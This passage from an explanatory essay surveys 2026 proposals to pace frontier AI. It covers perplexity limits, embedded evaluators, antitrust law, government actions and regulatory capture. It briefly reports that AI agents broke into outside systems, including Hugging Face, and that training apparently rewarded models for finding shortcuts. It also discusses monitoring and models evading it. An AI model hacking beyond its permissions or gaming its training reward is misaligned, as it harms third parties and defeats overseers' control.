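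Amodei went further than the staff statement in September. He had dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable in January, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for one and gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

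His plan has three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

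Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, extra time would be more useful now than it was in 2023, which answers one of the usual objections to slowing down.

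Amodei still rejects a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

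### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

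None of this limits speed, so a lab could satisfy all four layers and still train its next AI model twice as fast. Gan's model suggests that it might well do so, and that audits alone don't slow a race, because labs respond to better safety by speeding up. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

A board committee that hears directly from safety staff could still help. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a committee might have taken those warnings more seriously.

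The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they have somewhere to negotiate a limit. They disagree about whether they need a limit. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

### What is perplexity?

To limit progress, AI companies need a measure of it on which to set the limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text.

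Suppose a model reads a text one word at a time. It gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Its perplexity on those three words is

$$\left(\tfrac12\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac18\right)^{-1/3}=64^{1/3}=4.$$

On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

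OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The first two columns of this table come from Pachocki. The third can be calculated from the second if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
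| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

These small differences can matter because a model often has to understand a program to predict its next line. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On this view, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities, while most benchmarks test only some of those abilities. He also thinks another burst of progress in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so labs may not have long to choose a limit.

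Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would promise not to pass a given limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that this would require better tools than today's, which mostly read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Labs would also agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims.

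On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people and to loosen the limits as safety methods improved. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

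In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh on the design, because a limit that moves with the evidence can work well, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. But until somebody puts a number on the initial limit, a lab could support the proposal without changing its plans.

Some independent researchers welcomed perplexity as a measure. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural thing to track and limit. A colleague of hers thinks limiting it is much better than limiting computing power, because labs keep learning to get more from the same computers.

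### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

The main one is that loss misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability:

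| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was considerably more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could change their loss without changing what a model can do, for example by reformatting the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports this concern, since the company thinks its training had rewarded models for finding shortcuts.

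OpenAI's models show how much such a limit could miss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have blocked the unusually large GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure this effect in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading labs, two years at a fixed perplexity would still produce about a year of progress (plausibly between roughly 8 and 18 months). Ivanov is unsure that it would hold. Labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the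 limit might slow them even less.

Halving the speed of progress would still be a large change. But these results suggest that perplexity would work better as one of several measures than as the only one. Kaplan also wants to track overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup is the measure closest to the danger he most wants to avoid, recursive self-improvement without human oversight. It is also hard to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress.

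Loss figures are also hard to compare across labs. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Labs divide text into tokens differently, too. If two models assign the same probability to a line of code, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into eight, the second model's loss per token will be 25% higher. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, but someone would have to keep that text out of every lab's training data.

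### How could anyone check?

Amodei's plan is strongest on this point. Embedded evaluators work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee, much as government supervisors sit inside some banks. They can watch a model being trained, while ordinary outside testers usually see only the finished product. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

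The details of those agreements matter because if a lab broke a joint limit, its rivals would need to hear about it promptly from someone the lab could not silence. Critics have already complained that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from one METR report.

The evaluators would also need to know what to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. In Gan's model, a limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research would directly affect the race.

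Some kinds of slowdown would be easier to check than others. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a lab would struggle to hide it from people working in the building. A lab could more easily disguise the purpose of a smaller experiment, because some research improves both safety and capability. Christiano's proposal that labs pause the search for better training methods would be the hardest to police, because a useful method can be described on one page.

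### Would an agreement be legal?

A joint pause might break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including deals between rivals to limit output. As Felstead explains, a pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

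Safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because the law assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage it caused.

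The features that would make a pause trustworthy also make it legally riskier. A written commitment, a duty to tell rivals about dangerous results, inspections and penalties would all help a prosecutor show that the labs had an agreement. A scheme by Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, illustrates the difficulty. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

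| Version | How it binds the labs | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | Labs agree to pause together | High |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but still uncertain |
| Legal duty | A law requires the tests and the pause | Very low |

The voluntary version is legally safe but gives a lab little reason to trust its rivals. OpenAI's proposal falls between the first two. Kaplan says each lab could adopt it individually, which should reduce the legal risk. If the labs began checking one another's compliance, it would look much more like an agreement.

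The White House Accord doesn't solve this problem, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue even if federal officials approved of a joint slowdown. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal competition law, could issue guidance on safety agreements, and they have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. A law would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead wants any exception to be narrow, so that labs can't use it to hide ordinary collusion.

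### How do the proposals compare?

| Proposal | Measure | Limit | Check | Consequence | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June essay | Left open | A joint stop, on conditions still to be agreed | Labs verify that the others have stopped | Left open | Left open |
| Staff statement, July | To be developed | None yet | To be developed | None yet | Support from the US government |
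| Amodei's essays, September and November | Several under discussion | Speed limits set by law | Embedded evaluators | Would depend on the law | Legislation |
| White House Accord, September | None for speed | None | Internal teams, outside auditors and boards | Damage to reputation | Little needed, since it limits nothing |
| OpenAI, November | Perplexity, perhaps with others | Promised, but with no figure | Nobody named | None named | Labs could adopt it individually |

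Several of these proposals would work better together. A law could set limits on perplexity and a few other measures, have embedded evaluators check that labs stay within them, and fine any lab that doesn't. But only a government can pass such a law, so even the labs' best plan depends on a government that wants to slow them down.

### What governments have done

The American government has shown that it can stop a model. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Amodei's view that the government should have this power. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic put them back on sale on 1 July.

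An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis on Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice. The administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November, according to The Information.

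This lets the government impose a very strong penalty without publishing a rule for when it will do so. Labs can't plan around a limit they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The June withdrawal also affected one company while its rivals kept selling, so it did not work as a common rule. And it applied to finished models, so it did little to slow the research that worries Amodei and Kaplan.

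Trump does not want to slow the industry down. On the day he signed the accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. But he has accepted that the technology's "bad elements" need careful management, so his administration might support audits and restrictions on particular models. For now, it seems unlikely to ask Congress to limit the industry's pace.

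Britain has been more receptive. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. These could help with verification, but none is a limit on speed. Britain also has less power over the labs than the United States does, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

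On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order would bind all five companies equally without any agreement between them, which would avoid the antitrust problem. But a judge would have to decide which models count as too advanced and how to check compliance. Executives may also respond to the suit by saying less in public about the dangers they see.

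### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The leading labs could do this by supporting safety rules that they can afford but smaller rivals can't. Suppose audits and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year. Anthropic took in that much every three hours in the third quarter of 2026, while a startup with $12 million in the bank would have to close. Strict drug rules had a similar effect in the 1960s.

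One answer is to exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for young companies that aren't working at the frontier. This would protect most startups, though not one that was about to catch up with the leaders. The type of limit matters too. If every lab has to stop at the same level of capability, the leader reaches it first and the others can catch up. A limit on how fast each lab may improve would preserve the leader's advantage, so a leading company that asks for that kind of limit deserves more suspicion.

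The timing of the proposals has also drawn criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also suggest to investors that it is valuable. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

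These motives are plausible, but a binding slowdown would threaten the rapid growth that Anthropic's investors were paying for. Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival labs, responded favourably to the essay. They also have a stake in the matter, since a company that is behind has its own reasons to want the leader to slow down. By late September, OpenAI had less to gain from impressing the stock market, because Altman had said it would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

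We can judge a proposed rule by whether it would stop the company proposing it from doing something profitable, without settling what Amodei or Altman really wants. Anthropic's embedded evaluators partly meet that standard, since they might publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI's limit doesn't meet it yet, because it doesn't specify a number.

### Developers who stay outside

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Alibaba are not bound by it, and neither is Mistral, a French company that publishes the parameters of its models. If the American labs stopped at some limit, these developers could reach it and then pass it.

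But developers outside the agreement are some months behind, so a limit could still gain some time. The agreement could also lift or raise the limit if an outsider passed it. That would reassure a lab that it wasn't giving up its lead permanently, but it would mean that the least cautious developer eventually set the pace. Open-weight models make this harder, because once a powerful one is available, no agreement can withdraw it.

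For a longer slowdown, the United States and China would need to deal directly with each other. Amodei wants to pursue this while keeping restrictions on chip exports, so that China can't easily overtake American labs. There was a little progress in September, when the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. This falls far short of a limit, but each government would have to learn to trust the other's reports about its labs before it could rely on any promise to slow down.

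### Could a joint slowdown make things worse?

If a slowdown limited the wrong thing, the public might believe that AI was under control while the main danger kept growing. For example, a limit on releases would leave labs free to build stronger models for their own use. A limit on pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears.

A full stop could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities if no limits followed it. Loosening limits one step at a time largely avoids this, provided somebody still enforces the remaining limits after the first is lifted. Bostrom also warned that if the first call to slow down came too early, people might dismiss the next one.

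These are reasons to design the slowdown carefully and decide beforehand what the time is for. Amodei wants to use the time to study alignment in current models and to let the public debate how society should use the technology. Under Pachocki's more specific condition, labs would have to get better at understanding and monitoring their models before passing the next limit, so a lab that made no progress on safety would have to keep waiting.
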